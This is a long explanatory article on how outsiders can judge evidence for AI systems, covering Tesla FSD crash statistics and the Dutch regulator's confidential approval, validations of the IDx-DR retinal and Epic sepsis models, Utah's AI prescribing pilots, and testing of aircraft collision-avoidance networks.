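In US statistics it gave to regulators, Tesla claimed that cars using FSD are up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters investigated the claim in May 2026 with the help of 11 traffic-safety researchers. Tesla had counted crashes in which an airbag deployed for its own cars, but had used a national count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed for everyone else. Many crashes damage a car enough to need towing without setting off an airbag, so the national count includes much milder crashes.

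To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that average drivers have 90 tow-away crashes in 100 million miles and that airbags deploy in 30 of them. Suppose also that Teslas using FSD have nine airbag crashes over the same distance.

- Tesla's method compares 90 with 9 and makes FSD look ten times safer.
- Comparing airbag crashes with airbag crashes gives 30 against 9, or about 3.3 times.

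Tesla's method would make any fleet look safer than it is, because it compares the fleet's airbag crashes with other drivers' tow-away crashes, which are more common. A group of average drivers would have 30 airbag crashes for every 90 tow-aways, so they would appear three times safer than average. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, corrected for this mismatch using real data for Reuters and found that Tesla's tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. The federal data already included a count of airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made the fair comparison. Tesla has since removed Autopilot, an older motorway system, from its figures and now claims a sevenfold advantage, but it still uses tow-away crashes for everyone else.

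Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of all makes have features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla's own tables for regulators show how much this matters. They list crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, per million miles driven in North America from January to October 2025.

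| Road | Older Teslas without safety features, driven by hand | Newer Teslas, driven by hand | Newer Teslas using FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Main road | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Busy city street | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Local street | 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Even without FSD, newer Teslas had between a half and two thirds fewer of these crashes than older ones. Comparing FSD with the national average counts this difference as a benefit of FSD. The difference between the last two columns is a better measure because it compares the same kind of crash in similar cars on the same kind of road. That difference is a reduction of 40% to 69%, which would be a large benefit if FSD caused it, but is far less than a sevenfold or tenfold reduction.

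It is uncertain whether FSD caused the difference. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, and if they switch it off in heavy rain, crashes in heavy rain count against manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that readers should not treat the results "as causal estimates". Waymo's cars have no driver making that choice, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the places where its cars drive.

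Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) notes that the regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into a bad position and the driver takes over ten seconds before the crash, Tesla does not count it as an FSD crash. The office also notes that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla. Such missing reports matter most in the comparison with the national figures, since they could affect all three columns of the table.

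The last column measures the driver's skill as well as the software's. Former Tesla employees told Reuters about videos in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing. Crashes that drivers prevent in this way do not raise the FSD crash rate. This is acceptable for judging whether a supervised system is safe, but the figures cannot show that the software drives better than a person.

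### Why the European study cannot show fewer deaths

According to RDW, the European software differs from the American version and is not directly comparable to it. Evidence from European roads is therefore particularly important. Tesla had its own professional drivers cover about 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries and compared their driving with that of ordinary Tesla owners driving manually.

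Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed this work for Reuters and judged 793,000 miles too short a distance to compare crash rates. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.009 deaths over that distance. Even a system 50 times as deadly would have about a 65% chance of killing nobody.

Tesla reports no collisions "due to" FSD's performance. Its newer cars, when driven manually in North America, have about 2.05 recorded collisions per million miles, including minor ones. At that rate, a fleet would average about 1.6 collisions in 793,000 miles and have a 20% chance of recording none. Tesla's data suggest that European roads are safer, which makes a record of no collisions even less surprising. The phrase "due to" also means there could have been collisions that Tesla blamed on something else.

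Because crashes were so few, Tesla measured surrogates, which are more frequent events that are supposed to indicate the risk of a crash. A surrogate is useful only if it is connected to crashes and remains so when software does the driving. Tesla's surrogates vary greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

Honking is the weakest measure. FSD cannot sound the horn, so every honk comes from the driver, and Tesla trained its professional drivers to use the controls as little as possible. Outside motorways, they honked 87% less per mile than ordinary owners, probably because they followed their instructions.

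Tesla also counts indicator use per 1,000 miles, not the share of turns and lane changes that the driver or the system signalled, so a car that changes lanes more often scores better. The seven researchers considered both honking and indicator use poor signs of danger.

Hard braking is more informative, because people often brake hard when they have noticed a hazard late. The researchers accepted that it can be a better indicator, but said its relation to crash rates is not well established. A measure based on hard braking also misses hazards that learned software fails to detect, because the car does not brake for them. Former employees told Reuters about videos in which Teslas hit animals at speed without braking, and those drives would count as smooth under that measure.

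Automatic emergency braking is probably Tesla's best substitute, since it activates only when the car detects an imminent collision. In Europe, FSD cars had far fewer activations than hand-driven ones on motorways and main roads. But on local streets they had 683 per million miles, compared with 654 for owners driving by hand. Tesla replies that the FSD figure is based on only 37 activations in 54,000 miles, and the 95% interval runs from 481 to 941, so FSD may be better or worse there. Still, the study provides no evidence of an improvement on local streets, where people live and children play.

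Tesla's summary claims that activations in Europe were 77% to 97% lower, but its detailed table shows a 70% reduction on busy city streets and a 4.5% increase on local streets. Readers can find this discrepancy because Tesla put the table online.

The choice of drivers affects every substitute measure. A professional who knows the system well may be better at supervising it, and may also be a calmer driver than the average owner. Comparing the same professionals with and without FSD would have been fairer. Tesla had some data of this kind. In a separate study of where drivers look before changing lanes, it compared 16,013 lane changes with FSD and 12,294 without it, all in cars from its European test fleet. Before moving right, 92% of drivers using FSD checked a mirror, window or screen, compared with 81% of those driving by hand. This comparison is more convincing, although it concerns attention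 rather than crashes.

Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities and reports no safety-critical events. The cars passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Because the routes were fixed, many of the tests must have repeated the same roundabouts and crossings.

All seven researchers concluded that the European study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Tesla made a newer claim in September that FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manual driving in the five European countries that then allowed it (Reuters, *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*). Data from owners would remove the problem with professional drivers, but owners still choose when to use the system.

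### What the Austin crash descriptions revealed

Tesla has also kept details of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, from the American public. NHTSA treats the robotaxis as automated vehicles and not as driver assistance, so their crashes are weak evidence about the system RDW approved. The withheld details are still an example of what a company may regard as a trade secret.

Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 robotaxi crashes by mid-January in an estimated 800,000 miles. Tesla was the only company to withhold every crash description in its reports to NHTSA, calling them confidential business information, so the public could see that a car had hit a fixed object at 17 mph but not why.

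NHTSA's data began to include the crash descriptions in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* summarises several of them. In July 2025, a safety monitor in a robotaxi asked for help, and a remote operator took control, accelerated, drove up the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a barricade at a building site at about 9 mph. Two other robotaxis clipped other vehicles' mirrors, and one hit a dog, which survived.

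A reader of the redacted reports would have blamed the software for hitting the fence, but the descriptions show that a person was driving. This partly favoured Tesla, though it also exposed a risk in its remote driving. Neither description contains anything that would help a competitor build a robotaxi, and Tesla had already told lawmakers that remote operators could drive the cars.

Secrecy also made it easier for critics to make mistakes. Gioino reported that the robotaxis were four times worse than human drivers, based on Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for its drivers. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h, whereas the 14 robotaxi crashes included one in which a car reversed into an object at 1 mph. This is the same kind of mistake as comparing crashes that deploy airbags with crashes that require a tow truck, except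 that it makes the robotaxis look worse rather than better. Full crash descriptions would have let Gioino exclude the trivial ones.

Tesla also seeks to withhold safety information in the United States. Reuters reported in August that the company still asks regulators there to redact basic details of every crash involving its driver-assistance systems.

### RDW's defence and the experts' reply

RDW has a reasonable case for some confidentiality. Manufacturers give it design documents that competitors would like to see, and might give it fewer if they expected publication. In its April 2025 email, Tesla held back information until RDW had settled the matter of disclosure, which suggests that this could happen. A regulator that sees confidential documents may reach a better decision than one that sees only what a company is willing to publish. But Tesla needed the approval, so RDW could have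 insisted on the information.

Secrecy can also protect safety directly. In November, RDW approved an update with stricter driver monitoring. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that the update includes measures against misuse that RDW did not describe. Describing them might help drivers evade them.

RDW says it tested extensively with its own equipment, assessed how Tesla had collected its data, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. It says it did not rely "solely" on the manufacturer's information, and that contact with a manufacturer is routine and does not compromise its independence.

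The word "solely" matters because RDW told the press that it had relied in part on Tesla's data, as NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports. Judging by RDW's own numbers, this part was probably large. Covering 1.8 million kilometres in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h. At a more realistic 60 km/h, RDW's testers would have covered about 180,000 kilometres, a tenth of the total. Most of the distance must therefore have come from other driving, presumably by Tesla's test fleet.

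RDW also says it compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it. This sounds like the design of Tesla's European study, which the seven researchers criticised. RDW has not said whether it corrected for the difference between professional drivers and owners.

Karremans's statement that the disputed statistics played no part may still be true. Tesla writes that it spent several months auditing its North American crash data with RDW, but RDW could have checked those counts while ignoring the comparison with tow-away crashes. Norway's road authority, which has seen some of the Dutch material, confirms that the data differ from those on Tesla's website and show a smaller safety advantage. This is in RDW's favour, but outsiders do not know how large the advantage was or how RDW measured it.

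Five experts on the regulation of autonomous vehicles read the emails for Reuters and questioned RDW's impartiality, partly because its staff wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives with Tesla. An RDW representative also told the company that the regulator did not want to examine the technical details of software updates in depth. The emails show that Tesla pressed for a lighter examination and that RDW sometimes agreed to its terms. They do not prove that RDW left out a necessary test or ignored a bad result.

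Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules for automated driving, sees no reason why the details of RDW's tests and Tesla's performance could not be public. RDW did not explain to Reuters how such details could reveal commercial secrets. Regulators in six other countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also cited commercial secrecy when they declined to release test data. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* adds that the EU committee meets in private and that outsiders have no formal opportunity to ask questions.

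Carsten's argument is stronger when applied to test results. A competitor could learn something from Tesla's design documents, but very little from the number of times FSD failed at a junction in the rain.

### What a bare verdict is worth

An approval from a competent regulator is evidence even when the regulator publishes nothing else. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the regulator would approve a system it should reject.

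Suppose a regulator receives applications for 200 systems, 100 of them acceptable, and approves 95 of the acceptable ones. If its tests are strict and it approves only 10 of the 100 unacceptable systems, about 90% of the approved systems (95 of 105) are acceptable. If its tests are lenient and it approves 50 of the unacceptable systems, the share falls to about 66% (95 of 145). The verdict is "approved" in both cases, so outsiders need to know the test method to tell whether the tests were strict or lenient.

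A good track record can partly replace that knowledge. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components, and people rely on them without reading the test reports. But an ordinary approval means that a product meets a published requirement, so outsiders at least know what the authority checked. RDW approved FSD through an exemption from such requirements, so it had to judge for itself what counted as equally safe. Its record with ordinary approvals is weaker evidence of how well it made that judgment.

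RDW's verdict is further limited because it compares FSD with other assistance systems, not with a driver in a modern car who uses none. ETSC argues in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that independent research has found no safety benefit from such systems beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. If so, FSD could be "at least as safe" as other assistance systems and still prevent no additional crashes.

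A reader may reasonably infer from the approval that specialists with access to confidential data examined the system for 18 months and found its risks acceptable as long as the driver is attentive. The approval does not imply that FSD reliably obeys traffic law. Cook reports that, in tests in Belgium, it sped through 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally. The approval also doesn't provide a crash rate or any reason to think that the car could operate without a driver.

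RDW's statement about the months after approval is equally hard to interpret. RDW said that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the rate Tesla reports for FSD in North America, about 0.2 airbag crashes per million miles, one would expect three such crashes over that distance. Dutch roads may be safer, or the cars may have been lucky, though the chance of no airbag crashes at that rate is only about 5%. RDW has not defined "relevant", so there may also have been airbag crashes that it did not count, for example because another driver was at fault.

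Several disclosures would answer these questions without revealing how FSD works:

| What RDW could publish | What outsiders could then judge |
|---|---|
| Test runs by road type, weather and light, with the number of failures | Which conditions the tests covered, and how well FSD coped with them |
| The measure behind "at least as safe", with its margin of error | How large the difference was, and whether chance could explain it |
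| Who drove the 1.8 million kilometres, and how often they had to take over | Whether the results apply to ordinary owners |
| Drivers' reaction times with their hands off the wheel, and how often the system misses a phone | Whether the driver is a dependable backup |
| Monthly distance and crashes by severity, with a definition of "relevant incident" | Whether the system does as well in use as it did in the tests |

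RDW should be able to supply the last item easily, because it already requires Tesla to report every month instead of once a year. None of the five would expose source code, training data or network weights. Tesla has published mileage by road type, emergency-braking counts and pass rates for Europe, so it would be hard to argue that such figures are trade secrets.

If a document contains real secrets, RDW could show it to a few outside specialists who agree to keep them confidential and who publish their opinion of the method. Karremans's suggestion to share the research with parliament would be a step in that direction, if members could have experts read it with them.

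## Two medical systems: a published trial and a vendor's own validation

In 2018, the developers of a medical AI system published the kind of test results that RDW withholds. Their system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives its result without a doctor reading the images. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to diagnose disease on its own. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that it is now called LumineticsCore.

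Epic, which sells software for patient records, tested its sepsis model itself and gave the results to its customers. The model warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts hospital staff, who decide what to do. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

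### How the IDx-DR trial worked

For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease at ten US primary care practices. After four hours of training, staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures. The system, IDx-DR, then reported that it had found more than mild disease, that it had not, or that the images were too poor to judge.

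The researchers checked those answers against a reference standard, the best available answer for each patient. Certified photographers took a second set of pictures, which were stereoscopic and covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing what IDx-DR had reported.

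IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial, and at least one of the authors had ties to it. A contractor therefore locked the software before the trial began and held the images and results where the company could not access them. The researchers also set their measures of success in advance, with advice from the FDA. They published the protocol and statistical plan and offer the data on request, but the source code is not available. IDx-DR is therefore an opaque system with a largely transparent validation.

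### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

The researchers could compare IDx-DR with the reference standard for 819 people:

| | Reading centre found disease | Reading centre found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IDx-DR reported disease** | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| **IDx-DR reported none** | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| **Total** | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Four measures come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects: 173 / 198, or 87.4%.
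- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears: 556 / 621, or 89.5%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct: 173 / 238, or 72.7%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct: 556 / 581, or 95.7%.

A patient who has just received a result needs the predictive values, which depend on how common the disease is. In the trial, about 24% of the people had the disease. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people of whom only 5% have it, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. IDx-DR would detect about 44 of the 50 people with the disease and raise false alarms for about 100 of the other 950, so only about 30% of its positive results would be correct.

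The published sensitivity is 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%), and the published specificity is 90.7% (95% interval 88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates differ slightly from the raw shares because the researchers used a statistical model, which also corrected the specificity for a change in recruitment. Midway through the trial, the researchers had begun to look for people with high blood sugar to find enough cases of eye disease to measure sensitivity.

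Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true value could be lower than the target. IDx-DR easily passed both parts of the formal test, which was less strict because it only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Readers can distinguish the targets from the test thresholds because the researchers published both.

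### Whom the trial left out

The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, people who had undergone retinal surgery or laser treatment, and people with several earlier diagnoses of retinal disease. Its results therefore do not apply to a patient who visits the clinic because they have trouble seeing.

Of the 900 people enrolled, 81 are missing from the table. Eight did not complete the procedures, 40 had no complete grading from the reading centre, and 33 had images that IDx-DR rejected as too poor in quality. The researchers calculated that if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete grading, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, and the system would still have passed the formal test.

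Ten of the 33 people with rejected images had the disease. Counting them as missed cases would reduce the raw sensitivity to 173 / 208, or 83%, which is fair only if the clinic sends such patients home rather than to a specialist. Clouded lenses were a common obstacle. Among those who completed the procedures but could not be analysed, 48% had a lens that was clouded or impossible to grade, compared with 10% of the others. A clinic with many elderly patients should expect more failed attempts.

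IDx-DR detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, so the cases it missed were all less advanced. It did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The trial was not designed to test for glaucoma, and a negative result from IDx-DR does not mean the eye is healthy.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, where the experts judged the same images as the software. In the trial, the Wisconsin readers had better images and could find disease that the clinic's photographs did not show. A company that advertised only the 97% figure would have been reporting a real result from an easier test.

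### What Epic disclosed about its sepsis model

The first version of Epic's model, released in 2018, calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. Epic developed it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the encounters came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

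Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Epic rejects the charge of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators can see the full formula and that customers can read about the model's training and accuracy on a company website (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). The model was therefore easier to inspect than IDx-DR, but only customers had access to its validation, which excluded patients and outside researchers. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

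### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reviewed the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64), well below Epic's range.

The researchers then counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33%, and its specificity was 83%.

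Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. If staff had examined patients again at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case.

The negative predictive value was 95%, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 93%, because 93% of the stays involved no sepsis.

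An alert is most useful when staff have not already noticed the problem. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time and 183 did not. About 680 others had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics, so the model flagged about one in five of the patients whose treatment was late. The 183 patients are 7% of all sepsis patients, including those treated promptly, and news reports mistakenly gave that figure as the share of late-treated patients the model flagged.

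Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. In its statement to Jercich for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The 183 patients are a potential benefit, but the argument about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC would not change, because it measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

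### How both sets of figures can be accurate

Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, said Epic was not wrong in its analysis. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign in different ways, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Another team that used diagnosis codes found an AUC of 0.83 for the same version, at the top of Epic's own range.

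In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in the north-eastern United States. Staff could not see the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment. The researchers then compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis, so that only the definition varied.

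| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could truthfully report any of the three AUCs. A hospital that wants to improve its official quality scores would care most about SEP-1, even though Epic trained this version on Sepsis-3.

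Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, too. Such a model can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it was evaluated only on data from before treatment or medical tests. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

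The second version depends less on such clues. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. But it fell to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

The mix of patients changes the results even when the definition and timing stay the same. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Many of those patients were presumably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department,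 who were more alike, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released the second version in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at a public hospital in Cleveland, while the original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were much closer to what outsiders found than its figures for the original had been.

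Those figures were still hard for the public to check because the researchers got them from two Epic employees in a video meeting. Dutta and colleagues give a range of 0.84 to 0.88 for Epic's validation, also at three health systems. The difference is small, but a reader without access to Epic's documents cannot explain it.

False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy a threshold from elsewhere.

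The 60% sensitivity also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Better prediction does not necessarily save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

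### How much evidence the public can see for other devices

Most makers of medical AI do not need a trial like the one for IDx-DR. The FDA clears nearly all AI devices through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that this procedure does not require prospective testing on people, and that many devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation.

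The November 2026 review *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* reports that the FDA had cleared 97.1% of 1,016 authorised AI devices through 510(k), and that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2%, or about 33 devices.

The lowest count comes from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), which covers every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. A search of published studies and registered trials found that three of the 1,357 devices had been tested on patient outcomes.

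Testing for patient outcomes is a demanding standard that the IDx-DR trial would not meet, because it measured how often the system was right and not whether fewer people lost their sight. The other 1,354 devices may still have useful evidence of accuracy, and some makers may have shown the FDA results that they did not publish. An automated search can also miss studies. Even so, a patient can rarely look up whether a cleared AI device has improved anyone's health.

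### What zero errors would show in Utah

Utah is gathering part of its evidence after an AI has begun to treat patients. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health started a one-year pilot there with an app that prescribes acne medicine. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) explains that the app chooses from eight creams and gels, and that physicians check its work less closely as the number of patients grows:

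- For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
- For the next 400, the app sends the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards.
- After the 500th patient, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

Nolla tested the system before the pilot. The company's medical adviser told KSL that it had tried more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). In internal tests, the system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases, according to NDTV Profit (*AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*). To judge these figures, an outsider would need to know how Nolla chose the cases and how serious the disagreements were.

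If the reviewers find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the error rate, under the same assumptions as for the warehouse robot. The last column shows the corresponding limit for a type of patient that makes up 5% of the total, such as people with a rash that looks like acne. It is calculated with the exact formula because the numbers are so small.

| Patients reviewed without an error | Upper limit for all patients | Upper limit for the 5% group |
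|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 45%, from 5 patients |
| 500 | 0.6% | 11%, from 25 patients |

When the app begins to prescribe without prior review, a record with no errors would therefore be compatible with an error rate of up to 3 per 100 patients. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be 0.6 per 100. That may be acceptable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be a weak basis for letting the app prescribe riskier drugs. Neither sample would provide much evidence about how the app performs for an unusual group of patients.

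A perfect record would also be surprising. If doctors disagree with the app in 4% of cases, the chance of 100 cases without a disagreement is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. Another Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, had many more disagreements. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information for the other 9%.

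The seriousness of disagreements matters more than their number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated in an early update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the reported disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must also tell the state how often its reviewers agree with the app. If the state publishes those figures with examples of the disagreements, outsiders can judge whether the reviewers were strict.

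If the reviewers see only the photographs and answers that the app used, they may make the same mistakes as the app. The laboratory test of IDx-DR had this weakness, and its sensitivity was ten percentage points lower when the readers had better images. Examining some of Nolla's patients in person would be a stronger check.

The monthly checks after the 500th patient are least suited to finding a new fault. Suppose the app treats 1,000 people in a month and a software update causes wrong prescriptions for ten of them. If physicians check a random 10% of patients, the chance that they see none of the ten is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Nolla must also report harmful effects to the state within 24 hours, which could reveal a bad reaction sooner, but those reports depend on patients connecting the problem with the cream and telling somebody.

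## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for failures and proving their absence

Failures in aircraft collision-avoidance systems are so rare that random checks can easily miss them. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. Engineers can't judge a new system by waiting for collisions, so they search for failures in simulators or try to prove mathematically that none exist.

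### The decision table and the networks that imitate it

Large aircraft carry equipment that tracks nearby traffic and, shortly before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Regulators require a system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which follows rules that engineers wrote. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and works out whether a climb or a descent would leave more room, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react. It then picks the gentlest instruction that leaves enough separation. The rules interact, so even a small change requires extensive analysis. TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace.

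Its intended successor is the ACAS X family (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). Engineers assign numerical penalties to outcomes such as near-collisions and unnecessary alerts, rather than writing rules for each situation. A computer then calculates which instruction has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in a large table. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, while ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also tell them to turn.

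Standards bodies have accepted both ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021) reports that the standard for ACAS Xu came out in December 2020, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made international provisions for ACAS Xa applicable from November 2022. Wide use is still some way off. The *Next-Gen Collision Avoidance Act* (2026), a US congressional bill from January 2026, would require the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to produce a plan for deploying the ACAS X family.

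The ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate an early version of the table. There is one network for each combination of the previous instruction and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible instructions, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The instructions are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

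These networks were a research prototype, not the operational table. The results of the failure searches below concern prototypes of ACAS Xa, which used a table, and the proofs concern the ACAS Xu networks. Neither set of results is direct evidence about the ACAS Xu table that the standard describes.

### Three tasks for a tester who works from outside

For black-box testing in a simulator, Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, each of which needs a precise definition of failure. In aviation, the usual one is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The safety property, written ψ, is that this never happens:

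ψ: at all times, not (horizontal distance < 500 ft and vertical distance < 100 ft)

Let x be a sequence of disturbances, meaning anything the system does not control, such as gusts of wind and the other pilot's manoeuvres. Let f(x) be the resulting flight, and p(x) the likelihood of x in real traffic.

- **Falsification** means finding any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
- **Most-likely-failure analysis** means finding the x with the highest p(x) among those for which f(x) violates ψ.
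- **Failure-probability estimation** means calculating how often f(x) violates ψ when x occurs as often as it does in real traffic. As a formula, P(fail) = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}], where the expression in braces counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

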